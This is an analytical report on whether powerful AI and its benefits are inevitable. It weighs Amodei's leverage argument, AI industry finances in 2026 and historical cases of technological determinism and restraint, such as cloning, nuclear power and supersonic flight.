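# Are powerful AI and its benefits inevitable, and what follows for AI safety advocacy?

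## What does it mean to say that AI and its benefits are inevitable?

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that artificial intelligence might do. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). He began by explaining why he and Anthropic had talked so little about the benefits of AI and so much about its risks. His first reason was that they had more leverage over the risks. He wrote that the basic development of AI "and many (not all) of its benefits seems inevitable" because powerful market forces drive it, whereas the risks are not predetermined and people's actions can greatly change their likelihood.

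If Amodei is right, AI safety advocates, who press companies and governments to reduce the dangers of AI, should work on those dangers and leave most of the rest to the market. They should also not expect anyone to stop building AI.

Amodei hedged the sentence twice. The words "many (not all)" exclude some benefits, and the body of the essay suggests which ones. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace. He describes economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within five to ten years, but calls this a dream scenario, "not what happens by default". The Korea Times' *Growth is really easy; it's the distribution that's hard* (2026) quotes him from a later interview as expecting growth to "come very easily",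 but not a fair distribution of wealth or political freedom. So for Amodei, the benefits-by-default claim, which holds that markets will deliver most of AI's benefits without special effort, is mainly about inventions and output, not about who gets them.

His other hedge was "unless the risks derail everything". This one undermines the claim of inevitability more, since an outcome that the risks could derail is at best likely. It also means that a large enough catastrophe would prevent the benefits, including the new medicines, so making a catastrophe less likely also protects them.

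### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Market forces drive the development of AI, so someone will build powerful AI whatever any one person, company or government chooses (the inevitability claim).
2. Many of the benefits will follow from that development without special effort (the benefits-by-default claim).
3. The risks are still open, and deliberate action can greatly change them.
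4. Therefore effort has more leverage on the risks than on the benefits (the leverage argument).

The opening premise combines two claims, that markets drive AI and that nobody can prevent it. The second is about what would happen if people tried to stop AI, and it needs its own support because people sometimes do hold back things that others would gladly pay for. Amodei complains in his essay that regulation or misplaced fear has kept nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators from having their full effect, though they work well technically. These examples count against quickly concluding that AI will happen because there is money in it. They also count against the claim that its benefits will come by default, since what the world lost in those cases was mostly benefits.

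"Leverage" here means the difference that an extra hour or dollar makes, which doesn't directly depend on how much is at stake. The benefits of AI could be far larger than the harms and still be a poor place for extra effort if they were coming anyway. The argument also requires that the people making the effort can change how the risks turn out, not just that the risks could turn out better or worse. Whether safety work does this is a question for evidence.

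Amodei drew a narrower conclusion than the one in the list. He was explaining what an AI company should talk about, not where the world should put its money and talent. He also gave three other reasons, none of which depends on anything being inevitable: companies that praise their own products sound like propagandists, talk about the far future of AI tends to be grandiose, and science-fiction trappings put people off. He still wrote many thousands of words about the benefits, because he thought people need something to hope for as well as something to fear. Near the end he said that everyone, including AI companies, will have to work both to prevent the risks and to fully realise the benefits. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefits need no help, and it suggests that he meant the leverage argument as advice about what to emphasise.

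### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and prefers "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use any tool that a person working at a computer can use. It carries out tasks of days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he acknowledged that some people doubt anyone will ever build it. He put these questions aside, assumed that powerful AI would come reasonably soon, and wrote about the five to ten years after that. The essay therefore assumes the inevitability claim and offers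 little argument for it beyond mentioning markets.

An older term, "transformative AI", describes the same thing by its effects. Karnofsky, in *some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. One difficulty is that the scale of the comparison is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that one can list advances that might qualify, such as systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs, without a clear idea of what it would mean for them to change society as much as industrialisation did.

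For most purposes the two terms mean the same thing, AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work and could transform the economy, so this report uses "powerful AI" for both. The difference still matters because a system that meets Amodei's description could be inevitable even if the transformation is not. A company can build the system, but something like an industrial revolution involves a whole society and takes laws, habits, factories and a lot of time. Amodei accepts this, and expects the speed of the physical world, missing data and the constraints that people impose to hold back even a "country of geniuses" at first.

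### Four things that "inevitable" can mean

Strictly, an outcome is inevitable if it happens whatever people choose. To apply this definition, we need to specify which outcome and whose choices we mean.

"Powerful AI is inevitable" might mean that somebody will build it eventually. It might also mean that somebody will build it by a certain date, such as 2030, or that a particular company or country will build it. Or it might mean that AI will take a certain form, such as autonomous agents that replace workers rather than tools that help them. People switch between these meanings, and the switch is easy to miss because the first is the easiest to defend, while the others are usually the ones that matter to a decision.

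Gene editing shows that an invention can be likely while its date, form and inventor remain open. Given what medicine stood to gain, somebody would probably have found a way to edit genes sooner or later. Biologists now do it with CRISPR, which began as part of the immune system of bacteria. Amodei, who uses the case to show how much clever researchers can speed science up, notes that biologists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general editing tool. Any laboratory that thought to follow up the clue could have done so in that time. The tool also didn't have to come from bacteria, and a different one would have had other strengths and made other mistakes. CRISPR can cut the wrong gene, and researchers have worked ever since on preventing this.

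A determinist would reply that 25 years is unusual. Technological determinism is the view that human choices hardly alter the course of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of it in *The future of AI is already written*, where they argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Their AI example is about training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 only became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If such a short lag were typical, we could predict roughly when a technology would arrive, and not only that it would arrive at some time. But this is one case, and perhaps a special one, because people were spending a great deal of money to get exactly that kind of result, and nobody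 was looking for CRISPR in the same way.

The determinists' own evidence suggests that it is not inevitable who builds a technology. Barnett and his co-authors recall that on 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and that on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice for an almost identical design. If Bell's lawyer had not filed, the world would very likely still have had a telephone, credited to Gray. Such cases illustrate replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one actor stepped aside. When replaceability is high, a technology depends less on any one inventor and is therefore more certain to be built.

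The leverage argument works only if powerful AI is inevitable, or nearly so, in the "at some time" sense. But when it arrives, what form it takes and who builds it must remain at least partly open, because the risks depend on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that whether criminals can misuse a system depends on its developers' safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back. If all of that were as fixed as the technology's arrival, the risks would be fixed too, and safety work could not reduce them.

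Full determinism is therefore hard to reconcile with the leverage argument. Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever it chooses. Taken literally, this leaves very little room for developing them more safely. The Cosmos Institute's point-by-point reply to their essay calls this outlook "technocalvinism" and argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, takes a position in between, granting that automation is inevitable but denying that this is what curtails human agency.

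A claim of inevitability also has to specify whose choices could not change the outcome. Here, the claim is about any one person, company or government. Even if no company could prevent powerful AI by acting alone, an agreement among companies or governments might, just as a fleet could save a fishing ground by agreeing to stay in port when no single trawler could. Anyone who also wants to rule out an agreement has to argue separately that it would fail. Amodei did so in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, when he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped.

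### Two claims that pull in opposite directions

People often state the inevitability claim and the benefits-by-default claim together, as Amodei did. The two claims have quite different consequences for restraint, meaning any deliberate choice to stop, slow or limit AI development.

If nobody can stop AI development, restraint is futile, because a company that holds back gives up its position and the technology arrives regardless. But if the benefits will come anyway, restraint only delays them. Suppose governments somehow managed a five-year delay. On the benefits-by-default claim, the same markets would produce the same medicines five years later. That delay would do real harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years afterwards. But the harm would be limited, and one can weigh it against whatever the five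 years would add to safety.

The claim that AI's benefits will come by default implies that little would be lost by delay, but it doesn't support a permanent ban. The benefits come "anyway" only if somebody eventually builds the technology, so a permanent ban would forfeit whatever benefits depend on powerful AI.

In *Part 2*, dated November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These objections are consistent, but it is odd to make them together, because the drawbacks of a pause matter in practice only if a pause might be possible. Amodei then says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which suggests that he objects more because a pause is undesirable than because it is infeasible.

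### The main camps

Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize wants to speed up the automation of work, say that AI will end up doing virtually all human jobs and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to start it. Even they leave open when this will happen and who will build the AI. But they insist that it will take the form of agents that replace people, because they think mere tools will lose the competition. They want to hasten this because they also think the result will be good.

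Advocates of a halt dispute that point about form. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes to "close the Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while building many other kinds of AI, in the hope of getting the benefits from systems that remain tools.

Advocates of pacing want to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has been their most prominent voice since September 2026, eight months after he called even a substantial slowdown untenable. Alberto's newsletter piece *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's essay, ranging from the view that it was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing to the complaint that pacing is nowhere near enough.

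Some people doubt that AI will be transformative at all. Some of them expect it to be useful but slow to spread, like electricity. Others think that scarce data and social obstacles will keep even very intelligent machines from adding much. Amodei credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this second worry seriously, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. People with either view can accept that markets will keep producing better AI as long as customers pay for it, and still see no reason to think that this will lead to powerful AI.

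## How far do market forces drive AI development?

Amodei writes that powerful market forces drive AI, by which he could mean customers, who pay for AI because it is useful to them now, or investors, who pay for chips and data centres because they expect customers to pay far more later. Each group encourages the other, but investors can lose confidence much faster than customers can stop using something they rely on. The more AI development depends on investors' expectations, the weaker the case that it is inevitable.

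### How money turns into better models

Investors fund AI companies because they expect revenue. The companies spend the money on chips and electricity to build better models, which bring in more revenue and raise investors' expectations again. This loop is easiest to trace at Anthropic, because it published its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026.

Investors paid $81.3 billion for those shares, a record for a stock-market debut, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The valuation was about 22 times annualized revenue for a company that was roughly breaking even, which makes sense only if investors expect it to grow much more.

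Anthropic spends much of its money on computing, most of which it rents. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) lists the contracts in a draft of the company's prospectus: $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's, $86 billion for Nvidia processors that smaller companies rent out, and over $160 billion to lease Google's chips through Broadcom. By the time of the listing, Anthropic's total commitments had reached nearly $900 billion. The payments it cannot avoid are smaller, at around $417 billion in its October filing, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026), and some of the capacity will arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

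Whether more chips yield better models depends on the technology, not the market. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", which describe how models improve regularly at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. If that pattern broke down, developers could buy bigger data centres without getting much better products. Developers now also use their models to write the code for the next ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as putting this at the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI.

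OpenAI's revenue closely followed the quality of its models in autumn 2026. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. GPT-6.2 then got a lukewarm reception, and revenue stopped growing for two months, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. Customers care which model is best at the moment, so a developer that doesn't improve its models can lose sales even if they are as useful as before.

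Some of the investment is also circular. Alongside the public share sale, seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each, followed by AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. These companies sell cloud services or make chips, so part of what they invest can come back to them as sales. Anyone who looked only at those sales would overestimate independent demand. But Anthropic has many other customers. By September 2026, 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from somewhat over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

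### What the companies earn and spend

Anthropic is legally accountable for its figures because it filed them with the US stock-market regulator. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures reach the press through anonymous sources. Both companies often quote annualised revenue, or "run rate", which usually extrapolates sales from a short period to a full year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that this measure is informal, that the period can be as short as a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure.

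The way a company calculates revenue can change the figure a lot. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), from a small AI news site, says that OpenAI's annualised figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The lower number fits much better with the $10 billion that OpenAI reportedly took in during the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes that quarterly figure to an unnamed person and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites another anonymous report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. If both reports are right, OpenAI's operating costs were more than twice its revenue.

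The technology companies that build the data centres spend the most. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. That totals $720–740 billion, up from the roughly $640 billion the four had planned in January. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI accounts for the growth.

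| Measure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | The company, in its filing |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue, 31 October | $81 billion | The company, in its filing |
| OpenAI, revenue, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of September | close to $50 billion | The company's finance chief, in an interview |
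| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of November | about $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | The companies' guidance, which Fitzgerald added up |

The two developers' combined annualised revenue is about $131 billion, less than a fifth of what the four builders plan to spend in a year. The comparison is rough because the builders also rent computers to many other customers and use AI in their own products, but it gives an idea of how far spending exceeds sales.

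### Amodei's estimate of the prize

In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei works out what AI might eventually earn. He puts the value of all human labour at $60 trillion a year. A supplier of AI labour that charged 20% of what people cost, and had 25% of the market, would earn:

$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion a year

That is more than 20 times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn together. The figure is also ambiguous, because the footnote assigns the 25% share to "a company", while the main text divides the same $3 trillion among AI developers, chip makers and the businesses that build applications. If a single company had a quarter of the market and AI did all the world's work, the whole industry would earn $12 trillion. The more cautious reading is that AI does a quarter of the work and the whole industry earns $3 trillion. Even then, a dollar that passes from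 an application company to a developer and on to a chip maker should be counted only once.

On the cautious reading, the result changes like this:

| Assumptions | Industry revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Amodei's own | $3 trillion |
| AI competes for only half of all work, by value | $1.5 trillion |
| AI does 10% of the work, not 25% | $1.2 trillion |
| AI charges 5% of the human cost, not 20% | $750 billion |
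| All three of these changes together | $150 billion |
| Amodei's assumptions, but customers buy five times as much work because it is so cheap | $15 trillion |

The range is very wide because it comes from multiplying three numbers that nobody knows well. Half of all work is only an illustration, but there is reason to reduce the $60 trillion, since Amodei's powerful AI has no body and would need robots to compete for much physical work. He also thinks demand for labour would almost certainly expand if labour became cheaper, which would raise the total, but the calculation leaves that out. In the last row of the table, customers' total spending stays the same and a quarter of it goes to AI.

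The price is probably the weakest assumption. What an AI company can charge depends less on what a human would have cost than on what its competitors charge. OpenAI has already cut prices aggressively. A Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times found that 59% of executives at large companies plan to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because AI is costing more than they budgeted for. If competition pushed the price of AI labour down towards the cost of the electricity and chips, AI could be doing a quarter of the world's work while its developers earned rather little. Users would keep most of the gain, and the investors paying for the data centres would not get the returns they hoped for.

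Still, the $150 billion a year that results from changing all three assumptions for the worse is a little more than Anthropic and OpenAI already earn. That would sustain a substantial industry but not justify spending over $700 billion a year on building. The estimate is therefore good evidence that somebody will keep developing AI, but much weaker evidence that development will continue at its 2026 pace.

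### What else drives AI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donors rather than customers. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing power they thought they needed. The company reached a mass market only after it released ChatGPT in 2022. So for years before there was much to sell, the work continued because a few people believed that such machines were possible and that it mattered who built them.

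Beliefs still have a formal role at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. People who bought the shares accepted that they would have little say. This arrangement allows the founders to put other goals ahead of profit, although Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

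Governments have their own reasons to want AI. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. In 2024 China set up a third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Amodei expects China to build its own chip industry whether or not America sells it chips, a decision that is more political than commercial. Each of these programmes is worth only about 25% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026. But they would probably survive a stock market crash, and might grow if politicians came to see AI as a matter of national security.

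The armed forces are unusual customers. When Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, Anthropic said this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The dispute shows how badly the Pentagon wants the technology. Anthropic also turned down business that a company seeking only profit would have taken, and investors still valued it at $1.5 trillion a few months later.

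Investment in anticipation of demand is by far the largest of these other drivers. In another footnote, Amodei says he does not think AI's productivity yet accounts for a substantial part of American economic growth. Spending on data centres does, and he describes this as the market expecting growth from AI and investing accordingly. This is a market force of a sort, but it comes from expected demand rather than existing customers.

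Much of the money for AI development also comes from businesses that have little to do with selling AI. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes advertising, consumer and retail operations that fund the AI spending and are growing more slowly, in some cases because of AI. People who read an AI summary at the top of a Google search seldom click on the links below it, and Google earns less from the summaries than it did from the links.

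But much of the building is to meet existing orders. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, that Amazon's rose by 39% to $46 billion, and that Google has more demand for its data centres than it can meet. Some of those orders come from AI developers who pay with their own investors' money, so it is hard to say how much of the building is based on present demand and how much on hopes of future demand.

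### Is the market the main cause?

If market forces are the main cause of AI development, there should be much less of it without the prospect of profit. OpenAI's first years are the closest we have to a test. Its researchers did good work on donations, but the company concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted. No government or charity has since offered to replace private companies' spending. This is fairly strong evidence that the scale of AI development, and so most of its recent speed, depends on the hope of profit.

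Spending should also respond to bad financial news, but the evidence for this is less clear. At the end of October 2026, after Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported their results, their combined market value fell by about $900 billion in a day because investors worried that the spending would not pay off. Google, Meta and Amazon had each spent more cash in the quarter than they took in. Yet the companies hardly changed their plans. Meta raised the bottom of its planned spending range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its planned spending by the same amount, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

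One explanation is that the executives can see orders that their shareholders can't. Another is that they are convinced AI will transform their industry, or afraid of being left behind if it does, and will spend through a bad quarter or two regardless of the share price. Companies would behave the same way at first in either case, but after a year or more of weak sales, those responding to customers would cut back, while those acting on conviction or fear would keep spending until their lenders stopped them.

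Developers' product choices are easier to interpret, because they are building things that people will pay for. Anthropic's growth has come largely from Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and OpenAI has turned to business software, cybersecurity and advertisements inside ChatGPT. Market forces now probably account for most of the pace and much of the direction of AI development, though they did not start it and other forces would help sustain it if profits disappeared.

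### What would happen if revenue fell short

AI has lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found its results disappointing, and British funding for AI shrank sharply afterwards. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also cut its support for AI in the 1970s. AI had hardly any commercial market then, so government cuts alone could bring on what people later called an AI winter. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on programs that imitated the decisions of human experts and on special computers to run them. That market collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs and many of the programs proved expensive to maintain.

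A small number of researchers kept working on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, through both AI winters. They continued because they believed in the approach and could make substantial progress with a salary and an ordinary computer. Training a frontier model now takes an enormous amount of hardware, so a loss of funding would slow the most advanced work more directly than it did then.

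There were small signs in late 2026 of how a reversal might begin. Some investors who had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion were talking about $1.5 trillion within a week of the company disclosing some of its finances at an investor event, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). In December, news broke that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12% in a day. Nvidia fell by 8%, though its chief executive had also just been through a difficult Senate hearing. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering both that target and the valuation it sought.

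A larger shortfall would reverse the loop. Lower revenue makes lenders and shareholders more cautious, so developers can afford fewer chips. Their models then improve more slowly, and customers have less reason to spend more. OpenAI looks the more exposed of the two developers. It has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, about 15 times its annualised revenue, and press forecasts put its cash burn in 2026 at $45 billion. It says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last almost three years at that rate, but its bills will grow. Anthropic is closer to breaking even, and the share sales brought it about $105 billion. But its customers mostly pay for what they use and can cut back at once, while its computing contracts run for years. Its suppliers also borrow, and Anthropic warned investors that if such financing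 became unavailable, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

Until that happens, the same commitments push the companies to go faster. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars needs its revenue to keep rising and can't easily pause for a year. *We Should Slow Down*, a post on a personal blog, complains that competition and the need to pay off debts and justify valuations drive the two leading companies. The author expects them to rush ahead if AI is as powerful as they hope, and expects a major recession if it isn't.

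Even a bad crash probably would not end AI development. Google and Microsoft would still have other profitable businesses, governments would still want the technology, and smaller companies could rent the existing data centres cheaply. But a crash could delay powerful AI, perhaps by years, so market forces are a much better reason to expect that somebody will build it eventually than to expect it by 2030.

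## Does history show that valuable technologies get built regardless?

Even if money keeps somebody working on AI, a financial crash or a law might still slow or stop the work. Technological determinists think such obstacles matter little in the long run. They argue from the history of technology that people have always ended up building whatever was useful enough. Their critics also draw on that history, and have collected many cases of people delaying or giving up technologies they could have built.

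### The determinist case

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water. The paper's reason is that technologies form a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Inventors discover this tree rather than design it, and they usually make each invention soon after it becomes possible.

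If this is right, inventors who don't know of each other should often invent the same thing, and they do. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. The world still makes aluminium this way. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

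In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the classic collection of such cases, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas list 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Ogburn thought that a culture supplies the materials and ideas for the next invention, and that somebody will then put them together. *Social Change*, a 1924 analysis of his theory, calls the existing culture the "mother of invention". The sociologist Robert Merton later went further and argued that duplicate discoveries are the normal pattern, and that the ones needing explanation are those made only once.

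Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact end up with similar technology. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs also had irrigated fields, street grids, money, a concept of zero and officials who collected taxes. Similarly, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina, apparently because there are few good ways to build an eye.

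None of this would stop a society from refusing to use an invention it already had, so Barnett and colleagues also appeal to economic and military pressure. They say countries can easily give up a technology when a substitute works about as well, so they could give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also make electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and states built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses but couldn't stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They conclude from such cases that governments can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages but cannot forgo it.

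In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition might have this effect. He calls the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete for wealth and power, and each freely chooses whether to adopt a technology that would make it richer or stronger. Those that decline, perhaps for good reasons, then lose markets, territory or influence, or they foresee this and change their minds. Eventually, nearly every society that still has any power uses the technology.

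There is some support for the claim that leaders change their minds. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. The paper is about countries adopting technology from abroad, so its argument applies more to how inventions spread than to whether anyone makes them.

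Dafoe says his mechanism operates only under certain conditions. He stresses scale most, because determinism describes many societies over a long period much better than it describes one company or country over a decade, where historians find plenty of real choices. The mechanism also needs rivals who can seriously hurt each other and a technology that gives one of them a significant advantage. Without these, a society can safely refuse the technology. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas mentions Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who banned firearms for 250 years. Historians argue about how complete the ban was, but Japan was at peace and had little to fear from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

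The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader claim. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't specify when or in what order those capabilities will arrive, so it doesn't establish that AI is unstoppable, though people sometimes cite it that way. Bostrom also recommends "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. That advice would make no sense if the order of inventions were fixed.

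### What simultaneous invention leaves out

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases in which more than one person independently invented the same thing. Their list doesn't show how often people could have invented something but didn't. They had no count of such missed opportunities, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

Some valuable technologies seem to have arrived much later than they could have. Maas notes that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930, so over three million may have died in those eleven years, and penicillin would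 have saved some of them. The delay occurred despite this great need and without anyone trying to hold the drug back.

Duplicate inventors are also less independent than they look. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of customer. Their case is good evidence that the invention did not depend on either of them, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if everyone who could make aluminium had agreed not to.

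Isolated societies make a better test, and the results are mixed. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but had no carts or even wheelbarrows. The usual explanation is that Mexico had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push one, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya are a stronger example than the Incas, whose roads climbed steep mountains and often turned into stairs. The Maya built long, flat, paved causeways and still didn't use carts. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations all arrived at, so this case counts against their claim.

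One could reply that the wheel did eventually reach Mexico, since Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago objects that this is diffusion, because the Spanish brought the wheel. Drago also objects that no delay, however long, could disprove a theory that every useful technology arrives "eventually".

Maas's later essay *No True Scotland* examines another way to dismiss awkward cases, which is to say that premodern societies weren't really technological. If "civilisation" means monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them. The definition also leaves out the Neolithic Britons who farmed at subsistence level and still built Silbury Hill, a mound about as big as one of the pyramids of Giza. A view Maas takes more seriously is that only societies on the way to the industrial revolution count, because markets have guided invention since then.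 He replies that scholars still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody knows which earlier inventions were on the way to it.

He accepts, though, that we can learn more about the present from recent societies. This matters a lot for AI because Dafoe's mechanism depends on competition, and companies and governments now compete in a way that the Maya did not.

### What people have held back

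Grace lists valuable technologies whose progress or uptake seems to have been drastically slowed by worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more investigation.

The table covers some of the best-known modern cases. Nobody has a reliable figure for most of the value forgone, so the second column describes what people went without.

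| Technology | What people went without | Who held back | For how long | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Children who are genetic copies of another person, which few people want | Dozens of governments and nearly all scientists | Since 1997, when scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep | Yes, as far as anyone can show |
| Germline editing (changing genes that children will inherit) | A way to prevent some inherited diseases, though embryo screening already prevents many | Most countries with laws on the subject, and most scientists | Since CRISPR made it practical in the 2010s | Almost: a scientist in China edited embryos that became three children |
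| Nuclear power | Low-carbon electricity and cleaner air | Voters and governments in Italy and Germany; regulators and investors in the United States | Decades, from the 1970s or 1980s on | Only in some countries: China kept building, and the United States finished two new reactors in 2023–24 |
| Supersonic airliners | Long flights in about half the time | The American Congress, which stopped funding one in 1971, and regulators, who banned supersonic civil flights over land in 1973 | Over 50 years; in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban | Mostly: Concorde carried passengers over the sea from 1976 to 2003 |
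| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Little beyond a delay to some experiments | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | About seven months of moratorium from 1974, then strict rules that the NIH began to relax within a few years | Yes, with small breaches |
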